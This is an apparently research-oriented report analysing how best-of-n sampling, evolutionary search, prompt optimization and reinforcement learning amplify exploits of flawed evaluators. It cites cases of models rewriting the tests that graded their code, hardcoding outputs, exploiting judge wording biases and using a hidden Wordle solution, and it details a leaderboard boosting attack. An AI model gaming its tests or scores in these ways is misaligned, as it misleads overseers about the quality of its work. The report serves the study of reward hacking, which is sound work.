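# One-shot sampling and iterative search: how repeated feedback leads optimizers to exploit their evaluators

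## Four ways to optimize against a score

Many systems that use large language models improve their output by searching for a high score. A generator produces candidates, such as essays, programs or answers to questions. It consists of a language model, its weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt, and anything else in the model's context. An evaluator gives each candidate a score. It may be a test suite that runs a program and counts the passing cases, a simulator, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer), or a second language model that grades answers against written criteria. An optimizer then selects or changes candidates to raise the score.

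The score is a proxy for something its designer wants but cannot measure directly. A test suite covers some of a program's requirements, and a reward model reduces many people's preferences to one number. A candidate can therefore score high because of a flaw in the evaluator rather than good performance on the task. Such a candidate is an exploit, and researchers call the general phenomenon reward hacking. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. When the checking program used a discrete approximation of a condition that should hold everywhere, such as positivity, the search sometimes found loopholes instead of genuine solutions.

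For a candidate y the relation is

score(y) = value(y) + error(y),

where the value is what the designer wants and the error is whatever the evaluator adds or subtracts. An optimizer has access only to the sum, so a point that comes from error counts for as much as a point that comes from value. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical comparison of optimization through weights, selection and prompts, points out that some error is harmless. If the evaluator adds the same constant to every candidate, its numbers are wrong but its ranking is right, and selection by score still picks the best candidate. Harm requires error that differs between candidates, and an optimizer that can reach the candidates where the error is large. The value itself is an idealization. In practice researchers replace it with a gold score, a more trusted measurement that they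 use only for checking, and call the score under optimization the proxy score.

### The four procedures

One-shot best-of-n is the simplest of the four. The user fixes a prompt, draws n candidates independently from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) stresses that the method does not change the model. Rejection sampling, a close relative, generates and scores candidates in the same way but then trains the model on the selected candidates. In best-of-n, the scores don't affect the sampling, so the last candidate comes from the same distribution as the first.

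The other three procedures are iterative search loops, in which earlier scores change what the generator produces later. Evolutionary program search begins with a few simple programs. In each round, as Georgiev and colleagues describe it, the system picks some of the better-scoring programs, asks a language model to modify them, runs and scores the results, and keeps the higher-scoring ones as parents for later rounds. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop of this type in which the model receives a task description, the parent program, one or more earlier programs, the scores of these programs, and rules for writing the edit. The model responds with blocks of replacement code. A database then stores the new program with its score and, when full, discards some of the old ones. According to Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding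 Agents*, such a run usually takes hundreds to thousands of cycles. In the standard form of the loop, the model's weights stay fixed and only its input text changes.

Automated prompt optimization applies a similar loop to instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts each round with a prompt from a pool of candidates. It runs the prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects a score along with text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors or the criteria an answer failed. A language model reads the prompt, the record of the run and this feedback, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

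Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model itself. The model answers a batch of prompts, the evaluator scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly scored answers become more likely. Then the adjusted model answers the next batch. Developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, so that in Lambert's formulation training maximizes

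average reward − β × KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original one, in units called nats. A larger β keeps the two distributions closer together.

| Procedure | What changes between rounds | What feedback returns | What survives the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot best-of-n | Nothing | A number, after the last draw | One output |
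| Evolutionary program search | The stored programs that the prompt shows to the model | A number, together with earlier candidates and their scores | A program |
| Automated prompt optimization | The prompt | A number and often text, such as error messages | A prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Usually a number | A trained model |

How far an exploit spreads depends on the entry in the last column. A misleading answer that wins a best-of-n draw affects one user once, while a misleading instruction in an optimized prompt, or a habit in a trained model, affects every later input. Wahi emphasizes that people can read prompts, compare versions and restore an old one, an advantage over weights, which offer no comparable view. But a prompt may still have effects that nobody foresees from its wording, since one added line can change a model's behavior a lot and a long addition may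 hardly change it.

An engineer may also combine these procedures by optimizing a prompt, drawing several answers under it, letting a judge pick one, and later training a model on the picks. If the optimized prompt makes an exploit more common, the judge then favors answers that use it, and the last step trains it into the model.

### Three kinds of flaw

An evaluator's error can come from chance, from a bias in judgment or from a gap in the checking code. A benchmark task called transaction scheduling illustrates errors from chance and from a gap in the code. In this task, programs choose the order in which to run a set of transactions, and a schedule that finishes sooner scores higher.

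Chance error arises because any evaluation uses a finite sample of tests. The scheduling evaluator drew a single random workload each time it scored a program, so a mediocre program got a high score by luck when the workload was easy. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, a study of how best to divide a search budget, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) therefore rescored the best program from each run on a fresh sample, which removes the effect of luck.

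The same evaluator checked that a schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. One program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. It finished very quickly, passed the check, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Using new workloads would not stop this program, because it would skip 99 transactions in those too. A line of code that counts the transactions would fix the problem.

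Bias is common where the evaluator is a language model or a reward model. Wahi describes a production system in which an optimizer revised a prompt against a judge. The judge checked, among other things, whether the stated reasons for a finding matched a reference. After one revision adopted vocabulary the judge rewarded, the pass rate on reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Such a bias recurs whenever the rewarded wording appears, whatever the input. A different judge might not share it, though two judges can easily both give higher scores to longer answers or familiar phrases.

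Bias and code gaps are both systematic flaws, which the rest of this report distinguishes from chance error. Lambert makes nearly the same distinction between over-optimization and overfitting. In overfitting, the training score and the held-out score measure the same task on different data, and they diverge because the model has memorized examples. In over-optimization, the model does improve at what the score measures, but that was not quite the right thing to measure in the first place.

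### Where the pressure acts

Wahi treats weights, selection and persistent text as three places where an optimizer can act on the same flawed score. This scheme does not include a separate category for evolutionary program search. Like prompt optimization, evolutionary program search works through text in the model's context, but that text is a pool of candidate programs rather than a standing instruction.

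These methods differ in which behaviors they can produce. Best-of-n can return only outputs that the unchanged model already produces, so whether it finds an exploit depends on the number of draws and the exploit's base rate (the probability that the model produces it before any optimization). An instruction in a prompt can shift many outputs together, toward a useful rule or toward a shortcut. Weight updates can make a behavior common even if it was initially too rare to appear in any practical number of draws.

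Wahi's paper argues against any fixed ranking of the methods by danger, including one that puts RL as the most dangerous and best-of-n as the safest. A small numerical example shows why. Suppose that a generator has five possible outputs, *a* to *e*, and produces *a* half of the time and *e* once in 200 draws. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an average of 0.31 before any optimization. One evaluator ranks *c*, the best output, fairly high but gives its top score to *e*, which is rare and poor. Under best-of-n, the average true value then rises to a peak of 0.68, which the paper's formula places at n = 8, because *c* wins in more than half of the batches of that size. As n grows further, *e* turns up in nearly every batch and the average true value falls toward 0.10. A second evaluator makes its largest error on *a*, which is common and worthless. With this evaluator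 there is no initial improvement, and by the same formula, drawing two outputs instead of one lowers the average true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

The paper runs two other methods on the same five outputs. A flexible optimizer, which stands in for weight training, peaks at 0.67 under the first evaluator and ends at 0.40. A restricted one, which stands in for prompt changes, ends at 0.60. It can tilt the probabilities only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit. Under the second evaluator it falls to 0.04, so its limits protect it only from a distant flaw. These are exact calculations on invented numbers. The paper contains no new experiments with language models, and its stand-ins for training and prompting do not imitate how either works in detail. The example does show that the ranking of the methods can depend on where the flaw lies.

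### What a comparison holds equal

A test of whether iteration makes exploitation worse than one-shot sampling has to give both methods the same budget, and the choice of unit affects the result. The obvious unit is the attempt, meaning one scored candidate, but some attempts use much more computation than others. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs and counted tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens. A proposal in an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000, mainly because its prompt includes the program under revision and part of the archive. The ratio averaged 5.7. Either unit is valid, but they test different things. With equal attempts, the evolutionary search gets nearly six times the computation, while with equal tokens, independent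 sampling gets nearly six times as many chances to hit a rare exploit.

Search can also be measured in rounds. A search with k independent runs of t rounds each, and one proposal per round, makes k × t attempts. A total of 8,000 attempts could be 40 runs of 200 rounds or 200 runs of 40 rounds, and feedback accumulates over five times as many rounds in the longer runs. Best-of-8,000 is the extreme case, with 8,000 runs of one round each.

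KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved, regardless of the resources used to move them. For best-of-n, Wahi cites a known upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand draws. Online RL typically moves much farther than best-of-n, according to Lambert, so finished runs of the two methods have usually moved different distances. The distance also limits how much harm the evaluator's error can do. If that error varies over a range of width M, a shift of d nats can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). This limit is loose, since with M = 1 it allows a change of up to 0.56 for best-of-4. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the movement. Wahi constructs two sets of possible output distributions to show why direction matters. The set that extends farther from the original has the smaller maximum error because the extra distance leads away from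 the flaw. For prompts, the distance is often unknown because it can't be calculated from the number of words edited.

The choice of units reflects two separate causes of exploitation, more attempts and more feedback. More attempts make an exploit more likely to appear even if the generator never receives a score, because each draw has the same chance of producing one. More feedback changes that chance, because later candidates depend on what scored well before. An iterative loop normally provides both, so an exploit at the end of a long run could have come from either. The central question is whether feedback adds to exploitation beyond what the same number of attempts would produce without it, and if so, when and by how much. This question covers both how likely a run is to find an exploit at all and how reliably the generator produces the exploit once the run has found it.

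Some experiments separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts by giving every method the same number of attempts. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which searches for loopholes in simulated regulations, gives best-of-n as many attempts in a single pass as its iterative methods make over many rounds. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, gives every method 64 proposals and the same model, evaluator and rule for picking the winner. Its evolutionary search draws 16 initial programs and then makes four revisions in each of 12 rounds. The best score kept rising in the evolutionary runs, whereas prompting alone gained little after the initial draws. With attempts equal, the feedback raised the score. But the score came from the same 16 recorded traffic traces that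 steered the search, so its rise doesn't show whether the programs improved or the error in their scores grew.

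## How a rare exploit becomes a common output: the arithmetic

A simple model shows how much more common feedback can make an exploit when the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose that a generator produces a certain exploit with base rate p = 0.1%. Suppose also that the exploit relies on a systematic flaw in the evaluator, not on chance error, so it always scores above every honest output. The exploit therefore wins whenever it is among the candidates, and its chance of winning depends on how often the generator produces it.

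### One-shot sampling

One draw misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n therefore returns the exploit with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a base rate of p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one exploit in n draws is 1.6% for n = 16, 50% for n = 693 and 95% for n = 3,000. When np is small, this chance is close to np, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles it.

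A related limit is that best-of-n can raise any output's probability at most n-fold, whatever its score. It can return an output only if that output is among the n draws. An output with base rate p appears np times on average, and the chance that it appears at least once cannot exceed that average. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact factor as the product of a penalty and a correction. The penalty is the share of outputs that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1, so it is at most 1. The correction accounts for drawing the same output more than once and lies between 1 and n. For a rare exploit at the top of the ranking, the penalty is exactly 1 and the correction is almost n, so selection makes the exploit almost n times as likely.

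The limit also applies to a class of exploits, such as all essays that contain a certain phrase, because the probabilities within the class add up. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so an exploit that outscores the honest outputs by one point is selected as often as one that outscores them by a million.

Ordinary checks can miss a flaw in a reward when the outputs it affects are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which have base rates of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary samples the reward correlates positively with acceptability, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third is rare. By the formula above, best-of-16 returns the third output 28% of the time, and best-of-100 returns it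 87% of the time.

### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

The limit given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the same ranking. Give each output its quantile u, the share of outputs that score lower. If no two draws can coincide, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one, which here is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the highest of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

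log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers used this expression as an exact value for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. A model can produce the same text twice, which leaves fewer distinct outputs to choose from. If no output has a probability above δ, the expression overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact for long essays, where almost every draw is new, and inaccurate for questions with a short standard answer. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

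The n-fold bound limits the increase in any output's log-probability to log n, and the KL formula gives the average increase, which is less than one nat below log n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that connects the two. KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1, and the bound approaches log n as the order increases.

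For n = 16, the formula gives 1.8 nats. Raising an exploit's probability from p = 0.1% to 1 requires at least log(1/p), or 6.9 nats, so best-of-16 falls far short. Beirami and colleagues find the same quantity for a sampler that keeps drawing until a score passes a threshold. If an output passes with probability w, the sampler needs 1/w draws on average and moves the distribution by log(1/w). If only the 0.1% exploit can pass, the sampler returns it every time, after an average of a thousand draws. Given enough draws, the sampler can reach any exploit with a nonzero base rate without any change to the generator.

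A small divergence is also weak evidence of what larger samples will contain. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, there are five possible outputs, and the best one has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence levels off at small n and stays flat until n approaches 10,000, when the rare output begins to appear.

### Refitting the generator to its winners

Now add feedback. After each round of best-of-n, someone trains the generator to produce the selected outputs directly. BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, does this so that a user gets best-of-n quality from one draw. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, a single round makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the original. But the process can repeat. The best of n draws, each of which is already the best of n, is the best of n² original draws. After T rounds the generator behaves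 like best-of-n^T, and a top-ranked exploit has probability

1 − (1 − p)^(n^T).

With p = 0.1% and n = 16, the exploit makes up 1.6% of outputs after one round, 23% after two and 98% after three. The n-fold bound limits each round to a 16-fold increase over the generator that began it, but the bounds multiply, so three rounds allow an increase of up to 4,096-fold.

Refitting the generator between rounds changes the outcome even if the two methods make the same number of attempts. Take 1,000 tasks with 48 draws for each. One-shot best-of-48 returns the exploit on 4.7% of the tasks. A loop can split the same 48 draws into three rounds of 16 and refit the generator to all 1,000 winners after each round. In the third round, the loop returns the exploit on 98% of the tasks. This result requires that the exploit work on all the tasks, and that the generator learn it as a general habit instead of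 memorizing the tasks where the exploit won.

The calculation also assumes many samples. Over 1,000 tasks, the first round produces about 16 exploits for the generator to learn from. With only ten tasks, or 160 draws, there is an 85% chance that it produces none, which would leave the refitted generator no exploit to copy. The first exploit takes 1,000 draws on average with or without the loop, because this kind of feedback can make an exploit more reliable only after it has appeared. For an exploit a thousand times rarer, the ideal formula adds only about two and a half rounds, but a real loop would still need about a million draws to produce it once.

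Perfect refitting is another idealization. In one experiment in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model did not fully match its teacher in the first batch because the researchers chose a small number of training steps. If each refit closes only half of the gap between the current generator and its best-of-16 distribution, the exploit reaches 37% of outputs after three rounds and 69% after four. Such incomplete fitting slows the exploit's spread but does not prevent it, although an error that specifically erased rare outputs could.

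Sessa and colleagues tested repeated refitting on a summarization task with a learned reward model. In single-target runs, which imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 from the original model, the reward leveled off, sooner for smaller n. The iterative runs used only best-of-2 or best-of-4 in each round, but their reward kept rising. Both kinds of run followed essentially the same curve of reward against KL divergence, and the iterative runs went farther along it, as the formula predicts. The experiment did not count exploits, so it supports the claim that selection compounds across rounds but not any particular exploit rate.

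### Reinforcement learning

RL has no n-fold limit, and how much it amplifies an exploit depends on the size of the evaluator's error. In the distribution that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). If every honest output scores 0 and the exploit scores 1, the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of exp(1/β). An exploit with an original probability of 0.1% reaches 13% with β = 0.2 and 96% with β = 0.1.

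A training run approaches this distribution in small steps. A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights to make each sampled answer more or less likely, in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score. An answer with a below-average score has a negative advantage, so it becomes less likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this type, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the result for a pass/fail reward. If a fraction s of answers pass, a passing answer has advantage

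√((1 − s)/s).

This advantage is 1 when half of the answers pass and 31.6 when one in a thousand does, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. Real groups are small, which caps the effect. One success in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.6, and a group without a success produces no update. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain the exploit. The average reinforcement is the answer's frequency times its advantage, which is √(s(1 − s)) under Mroueh's formula. It grows from 0.03 at a pass rate of 0.1% to 0.5 at 50%. An exploit that is the only way to pass therefore spreads slowly at first and faster as it becomes common.

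Mroueh also proves that repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty have a limiting pass rate above the starting rate, provided the starting rate is not zero. An output passes if it receives a reward of 1, so the theorem applies to exploits as well as correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that without the penalty, when a fixed reward favors one answer, gradient ascent drives that answer's probability toward 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

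*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied a model that had learned to rewrite the tests that graded its code. It used the model's internal activations to estimate how strongly each attempt relied on a shortcut, then reduced the advantage of attempts that did so before the weight update. This suppressed the hacking even though the evaluator still gave it a high score, which supports the idea that high scores make an exploit more common through the advantage.

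### Partial credit

The exploit has so far been a single step, but many exploits need several changes, and feedback can then also speed up discovery. Suppose an exploit needs three edits in a fixed order, and each edit has a probability of 1/100 in any proposal. The chance that an independent draw contains all three is (1/100)³, so independent sampling needs a million attempts on average.

Now suppose that each edit raises the score and that a loop keeps every improvement. The loop needs about 100 attempts to find the first edit, then proposes changes to a program that already contains it. The second and third edits take about 100 more attempts each, for a total of about 300. If the edits could come in any order, the total would be about 180.

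The saving requires rounds and not just attempts. The table divides a budget of 1,000 attempts in four ways, with one proposal per round.

| Division of 1,000 attempts | Chance that at least one run completes the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 rounds | 99.7% |
| 10 runs of 100 rounds | 58% |
| 100 runs of 10 rounds | 2% |
| 1,000 independent draws | 0.1% |

If only the finished exploit raises the score, this advantage disappears. The loop discards a program with only one or two of the three edits because it scores no better than its parent. A single proposal must therefore contain all three edits, and the expected number of attempts returns to a million. A loop that also keeps programs with equal scores may accumulate the edits by chance, without guidance from the score.

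Whether a flaw offers partial credit depends on the evaluator. In the scheduling benchmark described earlier, the best exploit scheduled one transaction and skipped 99. Each skipped transaction should make the schedule finish a little sooner, so the score should rise with every step toward the exploit. By contrast, a password that unlocks full marks gives no credit for half of its letters.

Designers have good reason to give partial credit, since honest solutions often need several steps too. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training a coding model with GRPO: the fraction of tests a program passed, and an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With one attempt per problem, the original model solved 21.1% of a set of contest problems. Training on the fraction raised this to 25.7%, and training on the all-or-nothing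 reward lowered it to 9.2%. The experiment measured correct solutions, not exploits, but it shows that removing partial credit, which would close the stepwise route to an exploit, can also prevent a lot of useful learning.

### What amplification requires

A loop can reinforce only what it has sampled and rewarded, whether that is the finished exploit or a step toward it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) quantified this requirement by training a small model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 known tricks, such as answering with a lone brace, and how often the judge accepted that trick as a correct answer. A trick's exposure is the product of these two rates, and multiplying it by the 256 answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits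 per step. In all 12 of their main runs that ended in exploitation, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. Ranking the tricks by acceptance rate alone predicted the first one in only six of those runs. The original model produced the tricks too rarely for any to take hold, so the researchers first had to train it to produce them more often.

For an exploit to become common, later candidates must also inherit it. One-shot selection doesn't allow this because it leaves the generator unchanged. If best-of-16 returns an exploit on one task, the chance of an exploit on the next task is still 1.6%. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected number of exploits is about 16, spread evenly across the tasks.

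In evolutionary program search, a stored program passes the exploit to its descendants within the same task. Selection also preserves it, because an edit that removes the exploit lowers the score and the loop tends to discard the result. Changed prompts or weights carry the exploit to other tasks, and a changed prompt can do so abruptly. If one candidate instruction makes an exploit appear in 90% of answers and the optimizer adopts it, every later task starts with the exploit at that rate. The n-fold bound then limits only the chance of selecting that instruction from a batch of n candidate prompts, not how much more common the exploit becomes after the instruction is adopted.

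Memory alone can have a similar effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a test in which each model played 20 sequences of ten Wordle games, with notes that persisted between the games in a sequence and a way to obtain the hidden solution. Models often took several games to first use the hack, but after that they almost always used it again. With no memory and a constant rate of hacking, a model would have been no more likely to hack after its first hack than before it.

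In RL, hacks also transfer between training prompts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analyzed records of 325 RL runs on programming problems and fitted a simulator to some of them. The simulator includes a term for how much a rewarded hack on one problem raises the tendency to hack on others. The problems with the largest estimated effect included one where the model being trained had hardcoded outputs for particular inputs. Such hardcoding was initially much rarer than ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass the visible tests, but it came to dominate training.

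Finally, the flaw has to remain in the evaluator. In the refitting example, the exploit reaches 23% after two rounds. If a repair then moves it from the top of the ranking to the bottom, best-of-16 can return it only when all 16 draws are exploits, which has a probability of 0.23^16, or less than one in a billion. Selection would remove the exploit faster than it had spread it. However, the optimizer may then exploit another flaw, which the repair would also have to cover. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had won an earlier run and trained again, exploitation began 10 to 20 steps later with a different trick.

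### When a loop misses the exploit

The calculations above assume that the exploit outscores every honest output. With a pass/fail evaluator, an exploit often only ties with honest answers that pass. Mroueh's solution for GRPO multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to honest passes does not change. Suppose that 20% of a generator's answers pass honestly and 0.1% pass through an exploit. Even if training makes every answer pass, exploits make up only about 0.5% of answers under this idealized solution. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking has the same ceiling. On a harder problem, where honest passes are also only 0.1% of answers, the ceiling is 50%.

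Honest progress can also make the exploit harder to find. A loop that samples a modest number of answers will probably find good honest solutions before it finds a one-in-a-thousand exploit. It then trains on those solutions or uses them as parents, so its later proposals concentrate around them. Bagirov and colleagues observed this narrowing with correct answers. After GRPO with partial credit, the model solved more problems with one attempt, but the share it could solve within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They infer that some correct answers that were unlikely under the original model had become almost unattainable.

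A rare exploit can disappear in the same way. If honest training lowers its base rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, best-of-1,000 from the trained model returns it 10% of the time, compared with 63% from the original. One-shot sampling from the original model is then more likely to exploit the evaluator, because training has not narrowed its distribution. An evolutionary search can similarly miss an exploit. Once its archive holds strong honest programs, the search will discard the first step toward the exploit if that step scores worse than those programs, even though the finished exploit would score higher.

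The base rate alone does not predict when, or whether, an exploit will take over. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Some models that initially hacked more often reached onset later than models that hacked less, and runs with identical settings also differed. Drawing more samples per problem could make onset earlier, as expected if the bottleneck is discovering the hack. Presenting easy problems before hard ones also led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that correct answers are scarce on the later, harder problems, so a hack the model has already found has little competition.

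## Repeated queries to a fixed test set: theory and simulation

Feedback can inflate a score even when the evaluator's only error is due to chance. If the same test set scores every candidate, the error that comes from its particular sample of cases persists across queries, and an optimizer that sees the scores can learn it.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection alone produces some inflation. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best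 option's true value. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

For n equally good options whose errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the winner looks better than it is by about

σ√(2 ln n).

For any positive t, the average of exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of the n separate averages, which is n·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average largest error is at most (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals the formula σ√(2 ln n). The formula becomes accurate slowly as n grows. For ten options it gives 2.15σ, while Smith and Winkler's exact figure is 1.54σ. For 1,000 options it gives 3.72σ, and the exact value is 3.24σ.

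Equally good options are the worst case, since no choice among them can bring a real gain. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. A simulation error made their first published figures too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average overestimate as 0.85 for Δ = 0, 0.54 for Δ = 1 and 0.21 for Δ = 2. At Δ = 1 the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, so selection can improve the choice even as it inflates the estimate.

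Shared errors weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because at least one of the two is too high that often. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. Testing every candidate on the same set gives some of this benefit, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores.

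Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose true values vary between options with variance τ², and the estimates have error variance σ². The corrected estimate is then the average option's value plus a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the difference between the measured score and that average. Choosing by the corrected estimates removes the bias if the assumed distributions are right. Ben-Haim objects that an analyst often has no good source for these distributions.

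In one-shot best-of-n, the main effect of chance error is the optimizer's curse, which grows very slowly with the number of draws. The same bias arises when a prompt optimizer picks the best of many prompts on a small validation set.

### Submissions fixed in advance and submissions that use earlier scores

Much of the theory of repeated testing comes from machine learning competitions. A typical competition publishes test examples but withholds their labels (the correct answers). Participants submit predicted labels, see a score on a public leaderboard, and try again. Kaggle, which hosts many of these competitions, computes public scores on one part of the test set and keeps the rest private for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes how far public scores can drift from the submissions' true performance.

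Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of public labels. If the participant fixes all k submissions before seeing any score, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k·exp(−2ε²n).

Solving for ε shows that the worst error grows only as √(log k / n). With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, all the scores are within 3.6 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. With a million submissions, they are within 4.7 points. The bound applies to best-of-n because all its candidates could be generated before the evaluator runs.

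The bound assumes that each submission is independent of the test labels, so it fails if later submissions depend on earlier scores, which contain information about those labels. The error can then grow as √(k/n). Predictions made by coin flips show where this rate comes from. Each set of predictions agrees with the labels slightly more or less often than chance, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A participant who knows from the scores which sets are above chance can combine k of them. Their small advantages add up in proportion to k, while the random disagreements among them grow only as √k, so the net advantage is proportional to √k × 1/√n = √(k/n).

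Chance gains can accumulate only if the test set stays fixed. The scheduling benchmark described earlier drew a new workload for every score, so a program that scored well by chance did not pass that advantage on to its descendants. With a fixed test set, a descendant that gives the same answers keeps the advantage, and later edits can add to it.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt turn this idea into a procedure for a competition with two possible labels:

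1. Submit k sets of labels, each chosen by coin flips.
2. Record the public score of each set.
3. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
4. For each test example, submit the label that the majority of the kept sets predicts.

They call it a boosting attack, after the machine learning technique of combining many weak predictors into a strong one. The attacker doesn't need training data or need to know which labels are public. To the attacker, the final submission looks like any other list of labels.

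With 4,000 public labels and 1,000 random submissions, each submission's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.79 points around 50%, so the best one scores about 52.6% by the exact version of the optimizer's curse. About 500 submissions score above chance, and these average 50.63%. If they vote on each label, an average of 253.15 of the 500 votes are correct. This is 3.15 more than a tie, and the count has a standard deviation of 11.2, so the majority is right with a probability of about 61.1%.

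The attacker can do better by also using the other 500 submissions. Reversing every label in a submission with 49% accuracy produces one with 51% accuracy. Combining all 1,000 this way raises the public score to 65.5%, and weighting each vote by how far the submission's score lies from 50% raises it to 69.1%. True accuracy remains 50% in every version, because coin flips made for 4,000 examples carry no information about any others.

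The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of queries, using the normal approximation and 4,000 public labels throughout.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority of those above chance | Majority of all, with those below chance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 89.6% |

From the first row to the last, false accuracy rises by one point under selection alone and by about 28 points under the simplest form of the attack. The bound for fixed submissions guarantees 5-point accuracy with 95% confidence for up to about 12 million submissions, but the attack can create a 5-point error with about 200 random ones.

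Blum and Hardt's simulation used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were public, and averaged five repetitions. When scores were given to five decimal places, as on Kaggle, the combined submission's accuracy was strongly inflated on the public leaderboard but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels. Giving coarser scores is a weak defense, because the mathematical result still holds when scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

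The boosting attack uses feedback only once, despite its many submissions. An attacker could make all 1,000 random submissions in one round and the combined submission in a second, because only the combined one depends on the scores. One protection would be to score each round on its own labels. If a search has r rounds and each uses n/r fresh labels, the worst error grows only as √(r log k / n), a rate that an earlier algorithm cited by Blum and Hardt also achieves. Against the boosting attack, 2,000 labels would score the random submissions and another 2,000 would score the combined one, which would then get about 50%. But a search of 200 rounds would have only 20 labels per round, so the score of a candidate with 50% accuracy would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

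The attack relies on being able to set the answer to each test example separately, as a program with hardcoded outputs can. A candidate that must apply one short rule to every example has fewer ways to overfit the test set, so the figures in the table are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for ordinary program search.

### The Ladder

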